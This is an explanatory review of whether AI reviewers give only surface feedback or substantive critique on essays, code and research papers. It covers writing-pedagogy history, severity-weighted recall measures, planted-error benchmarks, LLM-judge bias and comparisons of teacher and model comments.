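# Surface Polish and Substantive Critique in AI Feedback on Human Work

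## What separates surface feedback from substantive critique?

People now ask AI systems to comment on their essays, code, research papers, mathematical proofs and plans. A common complaint is that the systems tidy the wording and query small details but don't mention a weak argument, a wrong design or a false theorem. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text. Here, "AI reviewer" means any system that uses an LLM to comment on a piece of work, through either a plain request to a chatbot or a pipeline of several steps.

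Complaints about surface feedback differ somewhat by field. For student essays, *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares comments by writing instructors and LLMs, summarizes earlier research as showing that LLM feedback can put too much weight on surface corrections and miss a draft's most important issue. For research papers, *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that the newest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, while human reviewers of earlier papers drew 8.4% of theirs from it. The paper argues that when most of a review comes from the appendix, "the feedback stays on the surface".

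"Surface" means slightly different things in the two complaints. Someone who objects to surface corrections in an essay usually means commas and spelling. Of the appendix-related criticisms that Ghosh and colleagues collected from LLMs, 54% concerned methodology and only 2.1% concerned presentation. The objection to those criticisms is that they address unimportant content.

### Why writing teachers put the argument first

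Mackiewicz and Thompson, in *The Global-Local Dualism in Writing Center Studies*, trace this distinction in the teaching of writing to the marking of tests. In the early 1960s Richard Braddock and colleagues recommended that markers score ideas, support and organisation separately from word choice, sentence style and grammar. They also noticed that markers still let grammar influence their general impression of an essay.

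Thomas Reigstad and Donald McAndrew introduced the usual terms, "higher-order concerns" and "lower-order concerns", to the tutoring literature in a 1984 guide for people who train tutors at university writing centres, where students bring drafts to discuss. Their higher-order concerns were thesis or focus, appropriate voice or tone, organisation, and development. Their lower-order concerns "deal with units of sentence length or smaller", such as sentence structure, punctuation, usage and spelling. They advised tutors to address the higher-order concerns first and not let the lower-order ones distract them. Later usage varies a little, but higher-order concerns are generally purpose, thesis, argument, evidence and organisation, while lower-order concerns are sentence structure, word choice, grammar, spelling and punctuation.

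The main reason for this order is to avoid wasted effort. In *Save Time by Making One-on-One Conferences as Efficient as Possible*, Bean writes that lower-order concerns are lower "not because they are unimportant" but because nobody can deal with them efficiently until the higher-order ones are resolved. His example is a paragraph full of comma splices (two sentences joined only by a comma) that the student needs to rethink from scratch. Most of those sentences will not survive the rethinking, so there is little use in fixing their commas first.

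Teachers do not always work this way. In *Responding to Student Writing*, Sommers (1982) studied how thirty-five teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma commented on first and second drafts. On one paragraph about the popularity of the Super Bowl, the teacher corrected the sentences between the lines, then told the student in the margin to expand the paragraph and make it more interesting. The corrections make sense if the paragraph is finished, but the marginal note calls for further development, so a student who follows both will correct sentences and then rewrite them.

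The student also could not tell which instruction mattered more. The comments offered "no scale of concerns", in Sommers's phrase, so a remark about spelling carried the same weight as one about logic. In a single sentence, one teacher told the student to look over the punctuation and to "think more about what you are thinking about". Students who followed every comment sometimes ended up with a worse draft than they started with.

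Another student in the study argued that the United States must use nuclear power because it is the least bad option, and also that nuclear power is quite safe and should be the country's primary source of energy. Each argument casts doubt on the other. The teacher's comments on the opening paragraph were so general that they would have fitted almost any essay. Sommers says the student needed someone to point out the conflict between the two arguments.

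Sommers also ran one of the essays through Writer's Workbench, a package of twenty-three computer programs from Bell Laboratories. Within a few minutes it had listed spelling and punctuation errors, picked out wordy phrases, analysed sentence lengths and produced a readability score. This feedback was purely about the surface, yet Sommers thought it compared rather well with the teachers' comments, which looked arbitrary and often hostile beside it. She found the same fault in human teachers more than forty years ago that people now find in AI reviewers.

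Sommers's essay gives no counts, so it doesn't show how teachers in general divide their comments between argument and grammar. Sommers later judged that it reflects "the absence of any 'real' students". Carol Rutz agrees in *Recovering the Conversation*, pointing out that the essay relies mainly on close reading of drafts and comments and leaves out what teacher and student had said to each other in class. A marginal note that looks generic on paper may have meant something specific to a student who had been in the class.

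Later software mostly addressed the same features of writing as Writer's Workbench. According to Hyland (2025), in *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, programs such as Grammarly have commonly dealt with linguistic rather than rhetorical features of a text. Hyland thinks that LLM tools correct surface errors well but doubts their advice on rhetoric, partly because ChatGPT's own essays contain few hedges and few phrases like "in my opinion". This evidence is indirect at best, since a system could write blandly and still read other people's work well.

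### A test based on meaning

Sorting comments by topic is crude, because changing a single word may or may not alter what a text says. Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte offered a better test in 1981. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, explains that they divided writers' revisions into surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, and text-base changes, which do. Surface changes include formal ones (spelling, tense, punctuation) and paraphrases that keep the meaning. A text-base change belongs to the macrostructure if it would alter a summary of the text, and Faigley and Witte counted it as a major revision. Other text-base changes belong to the microstructure.

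They tried the scheme on six inexperienced student writers, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer revisions than the advanced students, but made more macrostructure changes when they revised the inexperienced students' essays. The sample was small, but the numbers matter less here than the test, which is easy to apply to comments as well as revisions by asking what kind of change would satisfy the comment.

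The test has a gap because it measures how much the meaning changes, not how much the change was needed. Repairing one invalid step may make an entire proof valid without altering its summary. An essayist who adds a section on a side issue does alter the summary, even though nothing was wrong before.

### Scope, kind and severity

Reigstad and McAndrew define lower-order concerns by size (a sentence or less) and higher-order concerns by subject (thesis, organisation), then rank the two by importance. The pair works as shorthand because size, subject and importance often go together in student essays. They don't always, though, so it helps to ask about each separately.

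Scope is how much of the work someone must read to see the problem, from one sentence or line (local) to the whole (global). Kind is whether the fix would change the work's expression (form) or its claims, arguments or function (content). Severity is how much of the work's value, or of its main claim, is lost if the problem isn't fixed.

Programmers make a similar distinction. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared program. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company and asked some of them whether their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Of the 322 who answered, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. In interviews, developers attributed this partly to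 AI tools that clear up low-level issues before a person reviews the code. One described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but introduced a fault in the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed only after the code had joined the shared program. The difficulty was scope, because the fault lay outside the problem the change was meant to fix.

An invented example shows how the three questions differ. A town official writes a two-page memo about lead in school drinking water. The town tested one tap at each of its forty schools on a single morning and fitted a new filter at the ten schools with the highest readings. A month later it tested those ten again, and the average had fallen from 14 to 9 micrograms per litre. The memo concludes that the filter works and recommends it for the other thirty schools. It ends with a safety rule that caretakers must shut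 off any tap where lead < 10 micrograms per litre. The official receives five comments on the memo.

| Comment | Scope | Kind | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Effect" in the second paragraph should be "affect". | One word | Form | Negligible |
| The safety rule has "<" where it needs ">". | One character | Content | Fatal to the rule |
| The town filtered only the schools with the worst readings and retested no others. | Whole memo | Content | Fatal to the main claim |
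| The memo switches between "tap" and "outlet" throughout. | Whole memo | Form | Slight |
| A footnote gives one school 412 pupils, but the register has 421. | One number | Content | Negligible |

The reversed sign looks like a typo that a proofreader could correct in a second, but caretakers who followed the uncorrected memo would close the safe taps and leave children drinking from the contaminated ones.

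The comment about the choice of schools identifies a structural error, a severe problem in how the parts fit together that no local edit can repair. Lead in tap water varies from day to day, partly with how long the water has stood in the pipe. The ten highest readings from a single morning will therefore include some schools whose levels were unusually high that day, and those schools would probably have tested lower a month later even without a filter. The memo can't separate that drop from the filter's effect. Every sentence in it may be true, including that the readings fell, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. The town has to test again, with some unfiltered schools for comparison. The reversed sign is just as serious in its way, but it isn't structural.

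The remaining comments show why a comment's scope and kind are poor guides to its importance. Someone has to read the whole memo to notice that it alternates between "tap" and "outlet", so a count of global comments would include that remark as well as the one about the choice of schools. A count of content comments would include the one about the number of pupils, even though that number plays no part in the argument.

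A surface comment is one that can be addressed without changing the work's argument, design or result, like the remarks on "affect", "outlet" and the pupil number. A substantive critique bears on whether the work achieves its purpose or its main claim holds, as the comments on the reversed sign and the choice of schools do. The distinction depends much more on how severe the problem is than on its scope or kind.

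Severity is also the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on what the work is for. If the memo had used pupil numbers to decide which schools got filters first, the wrong figure might have mattered a lot. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting known errors in a work and testing whether reviewers find them.

The finding about appendices has the same problem. We can't answer any of the three questions from a comment's position in a paper, and a mistake in an appendix table can invalidate a result. Ghosh and colleagues grant that the LLMs' points are often valid, but they did not measure whether each one was correct or useful. Their figures are good evidence of which parts of a paper the models comment on, but weaker evidence of how much the models miss that is important.

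An AI reviewer that returned all five comments in the order of the table would have found every problem, but the official might still start by correcting "affect". The list lacks prioritisation, which means ordering or selecting comments so that the most severe problems come first. Sommers found no such scale of concerns in the comments of the teachers she studied. Bean's argument about wasted effort also applies. A new round of tests would mean a new memo, so fixing the inconsistent use of "tap" and "outlet" now might be wasted work, but the safety rule needs attention before the new memo is written.

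### When grammar carries the meaning

Many specialists in second-language writing object to the ranking itself. Carol Severino and Jane Cogie, quoted by Mackiewicz and Thompson, write that in drafts by less proficient writers, supposedly lower-level problems can block comprehension so badly that they affect focus, content and argument. In 1993, Muriel Harris and Tony Silva gave the example of a student who writes "Those students are boring" but means that they are bored, a small grammatical error that changes the meaning of the sentence.

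Fluent sentences can raise the same problem. In a tutoring session that Mackiewicz and Thompson transcribe, a student's thesis was that imperialism and colonialism are "unhealthy ideologies". The tutor suggested "unhealthy social structures" instead. The student liked the change, which gave the paper a different subject. The tutor then asked what "unhealthy" meant, and for whom, which gave the student a possible way to organise the essay. A tutor who had saved word choice for the end of the hour would have reached these questions of substance too late.

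The ranking can also do harm. Sarah Nakamaru found in a small study that tutors described their feedback as either "content" or "grammar" and hardly ever mentioned vocabulary. Second-language students who needed help finding the right word seemed to be asking for proofreading, which tutors learn to avoid.

Bean would reply that the order is for efficiency and isn't a ranking of importance. That works as long as the teacher can tell what the argument is. When the sentences make the thesis unclear, someone has to clarify them first. Harris and Silva have a better answer, which is to keep the word "global" but apply it to errors that interfere with the reader's understanding, wherever they occur in the text. On that view, "boring" is like the reversed sign in the memo, a small edit that changes what the text asserts. A draft too garbled to follow is a different case, a severe problem of form.

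So the objection shows that grammar problems aren't always minor, but some problems are still more severe than others. Mackiewicz and Thompson take roughly this position. They still find the higher and lower categories useful for directing attention, but they also want tutors to ask how a given change affects the meaning. This makes comments harder to classify. A program can check commas without knowing what the writer meant, but it would need to know that to tell whether "Those students are boring" is a mistake.

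Researchers who keep the two categories divide them differently. Reigstad and McAndrew counted tone as a higher-order concern, while some later researchers count it as lower-order, and style has also appeared in both categories. Two researchers could therefore read identical comments and report different shares of surface feedback.

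## How can one measure whether feedback reaches the substance?

### Counting kinds of comments

The simplest way to test the complaint is to collect comments from people and from AI reviewers, sort them into categories and compare the shares. *FOXGLOVE* makes this comparison for essays, and Ghosh and colleagues did it for the parts of a paper that reviewers criticise. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) covers 300 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The LLM reviews criticised missing comparisons with rival methods more often than the human reviews did, and computing costs less often.

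Counts like these show how a reader of the feedback will spend their time. Like the appendix figures, they don't show whether the feedback identifies the important faults. A reviewer that makes 38 remarks about wording and two about the argument looks superficial, but it has missed nothing important if those two remarks identify the work's only serious faults. Another reviewer could write only about methodology and still overlook the mistake that invalidates the paper. Telling these cases apart requires a list of the work's actual problems.

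### Recall, precision and the order of comments

Suppose someone has such a list. Two standard measures compare it with what the reviewer wrote:

Recall = real problems the reviewer reports ÷ all real problems in the work

Precision = reported problems that are real ÷ all problems the reviewer reports

Recall and precision are each easy to raise alone. A reviewer that objects to everything has high recall, and one that makes a single safe remark has perfect precision. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve LLMs on whether pieces of chip-design code met their specifications. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty pieces, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

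Neither measure distinguishes a misplaced comma from a false theorem. Severity-weighted recall does, by giving each problem a weight:

Severity-weighted recall = total weight of the real problems reported ÷ total weight of all real problems

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) weights a major problem 3, a moderate one 2 and a minor one 1. For code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses weights of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 in a score that combines recall with precision.

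The last measure takes account of the fact that people may stop reading:

Recall in the first k comments = real problems reported in the first k comments ÷ all real problems

It can also weight problems by severity. An invented example shows how much the choice among these measures matters. A research paper has 20 real problems: one fatal, four moderate and 15 minor. Three reviewers read it, and none of them reports the same problem twice.

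- Reviewer A makes 5 comments. They cover the fatal flaw, two moderate problems and one minor one, and the fifth comment is mistaken.
- Reviewer B makes 40 comments. They cover the fatal flaw (at position 31), three moderate problems and ten minor ones, and 26 are mistaken. The first five are all valid and all minor.
- Reviewer C makes 40 comments and misses the fatal flaw. They cover all four moderate problems and 12 minor ones, and 24 are mistaken. The first five include one moderate problem and two minor ones.

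| Measure | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor remarks as a share of valid comments (lower is better) | 25% | 71% | 75% | A, B, C |
| Recall | 20% | 70% | 80% | C, B, A |
| Precision | 80% | 35% | 40% | A, C, B |
| Severity-weighted recall, weights 3, 2, 1 | 31% | 73% | 77% | C, B, A |
| Severity-weighted recall, weights 20, 2, 1 | 58% | 84% | 47% | B, A, C |
| Recall in the first 5 comments | 20% | 25% | 15% | B, A, C |
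| The same, with weights 20, 2, 1 | 58% | 12% | 9% | A, B, C |

Plain recall ranks C first, although C missed the one problem that invalidates the paper. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 don't change that, because they count a fatal flaw as only three minor problems. B overtakes C once the fatal flaw counts for more than four minor problems, and A overtakes C once it counts for more than fifteen. The ranking therefore depends on who chooses the weights. One way to avoid this is to report recall separately for each level of severity, as *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) does. In its data, GPT-5 reported 46% of the concerns classed as essential, 34% of the recommended changes and 12% of the minor points.

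The share of minor remarks is nearly the same for B and C. Unweighted recall in the first five comments rewards B for opening with five trivialities. Only the last row reflects what an author gets from reading only the first five comments. An author who will check all 40 comments is better off with B, one with half an hour is better off with A, and probably no one should prefer C.

Published versions of this measure differ. Wu divides by the human concerns that the AI caught somewhere in its output, so a system that missed the fatal flaw could still get full marks for ordering. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) takes the k most severe concerns instead of the first k. On accepted conference papers, one system presented 10% of all its concerns as decisive, but 28% of its three most severe concerns per paper. Jin calls this "concern dilution" because many small remarks lowered the average,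 which made the system look more restrained.

### Human comments as the answer key

All of this assumes a list of real problems, which usually comes from human reviews. Jin extracts every concern from the official reviews and the AI review, rates its severity, and pairs concerns across the two sources. A pair is exact if fixing one concern would fix the other, and partial if both are the same kind of issue but differ in scope. Concerns that are merely on nearby topics don't count as a pair. An unmatched official concern is a miss, and an unmatched AI concern is a "phantom".

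Comparing AI criticisms with human reviews can't distinguish a valid point that people overlooked from an invented one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of those correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that did match a human one. Agreement with a human reviewer was therefore barely any evidence that a criticism was correct.

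Human reviewers also do badly by this standard. In the same study, one human reviewer's comments covered only 25.8% of another's, and a single AI reviewer covered 27.1%. A low overlap score may reflect how varied reviews are more than what the AI missed.

The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. A loose matching rule could produce the first figure and a strict rule the second. The matching is also often done by LLMs, which risks circularity, although the one Kim and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a small test set.

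A longer review can also cover more weaknesses simply by raising more concerns. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, against 11 in human reviews. On ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that people had raised, while a human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the other human reviewers. The researchers then cut every review to the number of weaknesses that a typical human raised, averaging over all possible selections, and most of the lead disappeared. This corrects fairly for volume, but it doesn't reward reviewers for putting their best comments first, because the averaging ignores the order of the comments.

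Overlap still helps authors who want to know what referees are likely to say, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the referees, or the AI, found what was wrong with the paper.

### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid relying on human reviews by planting errors in papers and checking whether the AI finds them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) listed 62 types of error found in experimental psychology, planted 100 errors in ten published papers, ran the papers through AI reviewers and had an LLM check which comments matched a planted error. The first set was useless because the systems found nearly every error, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The best system caught 71 of the final 100. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

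This design measures recall on known problems, but it doesn't measure precision. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the rest were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) partly addresses this by having the systems review an unaltered copy of each paper as well as three altered copies, each with about four errors that range from subtle to blatant. Complaints about the unaltered copy give a rough estimate of false alarms, since published papers also have genuine faults.

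What a planted error tests depends on how it was made. One example in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times, while the results still give the old number. In another, the altered text says that a system was trained and tested on the same data, although the methods section says otherwise. The second would be a fatal flaw if true, but a reviewer can catch either error by noticing that two sentences disagree, without judging whether the study was well designed. A structural error like the one in the school-water memo is much harder to plant, because the whole work has to be built around it.

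Planted errors can also be too conspicuous. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of planted contradictions in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. Mahmud compared planted and unplanted errors directly, using two versions of each of 42 chip designs, one with a planted bug and the other with a bug that an LLM had introduced while writing the code. The twelve reviewing models missed the planted bug in 9 of 504 cases and the LLM's bug in 28 of 504. Mahmud explains that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while the LLM's bug is part of code that the LLM wrote to look right.

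*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that answers questions from a database. Checks that relied on an LLM's judgement held back 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced itself. Even the higher figures overstate how well the checks detect errors, because the system also held back at least a third of the unaltered correct answers.

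Both comparisons suggest that planted errors make reviewers look better than they are. But both concern code or database queries, and Litvak's deletions show that planted errors can also be very hard to find. Litvak says nobody knows how well the planted errors represent natural ones in research papers.

### Errors that were already there

Another option is to use works with real mistakes that later came to light, such as papers with a published correction or retraction. These errors occurred naturally, and many got past human reviewers. However, they include only errors that someone noticed and thought serious enough to act on, so the faults that everyone misses are absent. Some retractions, such as those for fabricated data, may involve problems that no reader could detect from the text. An LLM may also have seen the correction notice in training, so it could be remembering the error instead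 of finding it. Because the paper may contain other mistakes that nobody has listed, this method can't measure precision.

The record of known errors also needs checking. Mahmud started with 120 pieces of code that had failed an automatic test. In six, the logic was fine and a quirk of the simulator caused the failure. Those six made up half of all the "missed bugs", even though the models had been right about them.

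A measure also has to check whether the feedback explains the fault correctly, not just whether it labels the work faulty. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of Mahmud's faulty pieces as faulty, but it correctly explained what was wrong in only 41%. An author given the wrong explanation would look for the problem in the wrong place.

### Ratings by authors, experts and LLMs

Asking people to rate the feedback requires no list of errors, and it can capture things that the other designs miss, such as whether a comment is clear enough to act on. Kim and colleagues asked their scientists whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, then whether a significant one had enough evidence behind it. Significance is difficult to judge even for specialists who have the paper in front of them. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8%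 of the time, but on its significance, which had three levels to choose from, only 59.9% of the time.

Rating individual comments can't reveal problems that nobody mentioned. Rating a whole review could in principle, but the review's length biases the ratings. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any criticism, using methods such as repeating summaries and copying in the paper's abstract. Each of 458 researchers then rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The largest effect on any single criterion was 0.83 points on a five-point scale, for coverage, which should reflect what a review left out.

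Authors are biased against reviews that recommend rejecting their paper. They rated these reviews 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, after Goldberg and colleagues controlled for length and quality. Authors may therefore give a reviewer a poor rating for finding a fatal flaw.

LLM judges are cheaper, but they can be very generous to LLM reviews. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave its own reviews of ICLR papers an average of 6.7 out of 7 and human reviews 3.5. It also gave its own reviews full marks for coverage, although they contained only about half of the weaknesses that people had raised. GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454, so length may partly explain the high scores. It can't fully explain them, because Llama 4's reviews were four times as long as the human ones and scored no higher.

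A preference for LLM-written text may be another part of it. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had LLMs choose between two products or two research papers, one described by a person and the other by an LLM. The models usually picked the item with the LLM's description, while human judges tended to choose the products described by people. For paper abstracts, people also tended to prefer GPT-4's version, so the LLM may have written better abstracts, and the researchers call that result inconclusive.

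*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed data from a later version of the experiment, in which five models both wrote product descriptions and chose between them. Every model preferred GPT-4's descriptions to human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But models favoured their own text over other models' text by only about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. If the same pattern holds for reviews, which neither study tested, using a judge from a different company won't remove the bias.

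A better check is to compare texts in the same style. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also used a judge from another company, checked claims against the manuscripts and had former journal editors judge a sample.

### The quality of the revised work

If the purpose of feedback is better work, the most direct test is to randomly assign people to receive feedback, a different kind of feedback, or none, and have graders compare the revised versions without knowing which group each came from. The group without feedback is essential because second drafts tend to improve anyway.

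The result depends on the writer as much as on the reviewer, because the writer may ignore an excellent comment or not know how to act on it. The time allowed matters even more, since surface faults are quick to fix. An official with an hour to revise the school-water memo could correct "affect", the inconsistent terms and the reversed sign, but couldn't run another round of tests. A grader might then see more improvement after proofreading than after criticism that showed the conclusion was unsupported. Ideally, that criticism might lead the official to withdraw the memo, in which case the grader would have no revision to assess.

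### A fair comparison with people

Any of these designs can include human reviewers, but the comparison means little unless the humans and the AI do the same task, starting with the same text. Authors revise their papers after review, so an AI that reads the final version can't find faults they have already fixed. Jin's systems read the final versions of accepted papers. Of 170 concerns that the conference considered resolved, 130 already had a visible fix in those versions. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the ICLR papers before the revised versions appeared, and Kim and colleagues used manuscripts posted before review.

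Differences in reviewers' instructions are easier to overlook. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper but set no limit for the human reviewers, who averaged 8.8. They describe this as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could equally raise the share of the AI's criticisms that are good, since a reviewer limited to five will probably leave out the weakest. The number of reviewers also matters, because comparing ten AI reviewers with one human referee mostly tests the value of having ten reviewers. When Wu went from four AI reviewers to ten, recall rose from 72% to 85%, but the comments per paper rose from 38 to 94.

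People also need enough time and a reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to state at least how long the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit they must also describe the participants' incentives and how long a typical question took.

Expertise is the hardest condition to meet. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their tasks and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. At least two researchers attempted each task, with equal computing and time budgets, and the better attempt became the human standard. Choosing such a demanding standard makes a large difference. In Kim and colleagues' study, the best human reviewer of each paper made criticisms that were correct, significant and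 well supported 48.2% of the time, and the worst did so 36.2% of the time. Whether an AI reviewer that managed 42% beat the human standard would depend on which reviewer the researchers chose.

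## What do AI systems comment on in student essays?

### What teachers mark

We can't judge whether an AI reviewer comments too often on commas without knowing how often teachers do. *Teachers' Rhetorical Comments on Student Papers* (Connors and Lunsford, 1993), an early large count of teachers' comments, used 3,000 papers marked by 300 teachers. Connors and Lunsford had 26 composition teachers read the papers, but asked them to look only at the general comments at the beginning or end and to ignore anything that wasn't about rhetorical effectiveness. The study therefore describes how the 300 teachers discussed a paper's rhetoric, but not how many commas they corrected.

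*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,021 comments that 61 experienced English teachers in US middle and high schools attached to passages in 448 essays. In 48% of the comments, the teacher asked for a mechanical fix, meaning one that takes no judgement or new reasoning, such as correcting the spelling of "necessary". An LLM classified the comments, and its labels matched human labels 96% of the time on a sample of 100.

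College instructors seem to comment differently. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) collected 564 drafts from nine English classes at one university, with 5,684 instructor notes on particular passages. The notes mostly invited students to reflect instead of telling them what to change, and they dealt with matters like voice, the development of ideas and whether a reader would stay interested. The paper doesn't give a count by topic, so the contrast is loose. Still, an AI reviewer that made half its comments about mechanics would seem rather superficial compared with these instructors, though normal compared with the school teachers.

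### What models choose when nobody tells them what to look for

The first studies of ChatGPT's feedback disagreed about what it comments on. *Stretching AI's reach* (Lo, Wong and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several of them. Guo and Wang (2024) found that ChatGPT spread its comments more evenly than teachers did across content, organisation and language. Lin and Crosthwaite (2024) found that GPT-4 focused on local problems and often rewrote sentences that were already correct. Yoon and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT relied on linking words to judge coherence. It called texts with linking words coherent even when the reasoning had obvious gaps, and it faulted coherent texts that lacked such words.

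A 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues, now a standard reference, compared ChatGPT's feedback with human feedback. One fault they found was that ChatGPT sometimes told students a key point was missing when it was in the essay. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence both that people focus more on the important issues in their feedback and that the two kinds of feedback are broadly comparable. Both could be true, since a set of comments can be good on average and still omit the most important one. But the study tested a model that is now several generations old, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

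Mah, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, compared LLM feedback with that of 12 expert teachers. The LLMs mainly corrected sentences and treated the students as novices who needed remedial help. The teachers commented at several levels, from the sentence upwards, and treated the students as writers with decisions to make. Because the study was qualitative and its few teachers were chosen for their skill, it shows a difference in kind but doesn't measure its size.

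Tan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, asked six models to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would help the student revise. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.6 27B and two much smaller ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The instructions favoured neither grammar nor argument, and each comment had to refer to a passage, as the teachers' comments did. A comment could fall into more than one category.

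| What the comment contained | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| A request for more text | 18% | 28% |
| A direct correction | 25% | 56% |
| A command | 47% | 73% |

This is the best evidence so far that the common complaint holds for essays when the instructions are open. The models showed a stronger form of a habit that teachers already had. Few of the teachers' comments asked students to connect ideas across the essay, work out what an idea implied or judge their own writing, and such comments were even rarer among the models. The 73% covers all six models, so the figure for GPT-5.2 alone could be higher or lower.

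Requests for more text are hard to classify as surface or substantive. "Consider adding more detail here" is about content, so a count of surface comments would leave it out. But it can be said of almost any paragraph, and a student can satisfy it without thinking harder about the argument.

The same problem came up when Tan and colleagues trained the two smallest models on the teachers' comments. The models learned to ask questions but asked too many. 41.5% of their comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the training comments, and many of the questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" Only about 75% of the trained models' comments passed a check for accuracy and relevance, a smaller share than before training, even though a tally of comment types would show the added questions as a step toward substance.

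Three LLM judges screened every comment for accuracy, and they wrongly rejected some of the teachers' comments. They rated GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash accurate 100% of the time and the teachers 88.6%. When the researchers read the teachers' rejected comments, they found that some were indeed wrong or unintelligible, but others correctly pointed out that a claim conflicted with something earlier in the essay. Although the judges had the full essay, they rejected comments that made sense only in light of the whole essay, which are the ones a student with a muddled argument most needs.

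Another way to test the models is to see which of the teachers' comments they reproduce. Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula (2025), in *Comparing AI and human feedback at higher education*, gave ChatGPT 4o 117 paragraphs and essays by 56 Turkish students of English, whose three teachers had also commented on them. About 88% of ChatGPT's comments were correct and suited to the students' level. The share of the teachers' comments that it matched varied greatly by category:

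| Category | Teachers' comments that ChatGPT 4o also made |
|---|---|
| Mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals) | 68% |
| Grammar | 65% |
| Vocabulary | 51% |
| Content | 23% |
| Organisation | 23% |

Part of the drop probably occurs because spelling has right answers and content mostly doesn't, rather than because ChatGPT is worse at judging content. Two teachers would no doubt agree on a misspelling more often than on which idea needs developing. The finer categories fit this explanation. ChatGPT matched all of the teachers' comments on capital letters and 85% of those on spelling, but only 36% of those on punctuation and 38% of those on word choice, which are also surface features but depend more on taste. Without a second set of teachers to compare, we can't tell how much the 23% reflects ChatGPT's failure and how much it reflects ordinary disagreement.

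### When the instructions ask only about argument

The results of *FOXGLOVE*, a study by Liu and colleagues, are much more favorable to the models. Fourteen writing instructors and four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Next 80B and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote 2,340 comments on 69 argumentative essays by twelfth-grade students. Each comment on a passage addressed one of five parts of an argument: the writer's position, the claims that support it, the evidence, a counterclaim or a rebuttal. Instructors and models divided their comments among these parts in nearly the same way. Claims were the subject of 40% of the instructors' comments and 41% of the models', and rebuttals were the subject of about 6% of each.

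The instructions explain much of the similarity in shares. They ruled out comments on grammar, punctuation, spelling and sentence structure, and gave every reviewer the same three parts of the argument to address in each essay, chosen at random from those that an earlier assessment had found lacking. The reviewers therefore didn't have to work out where the argument was weak. The study does show that models can write a full set of comments about argument when asked. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B were also in the study by Tan and colleagues, where the models mostly suggested mechanical fixes. An inability to discuss anything else can't explain that heavy emphasis on mechanics, at least for these two models.

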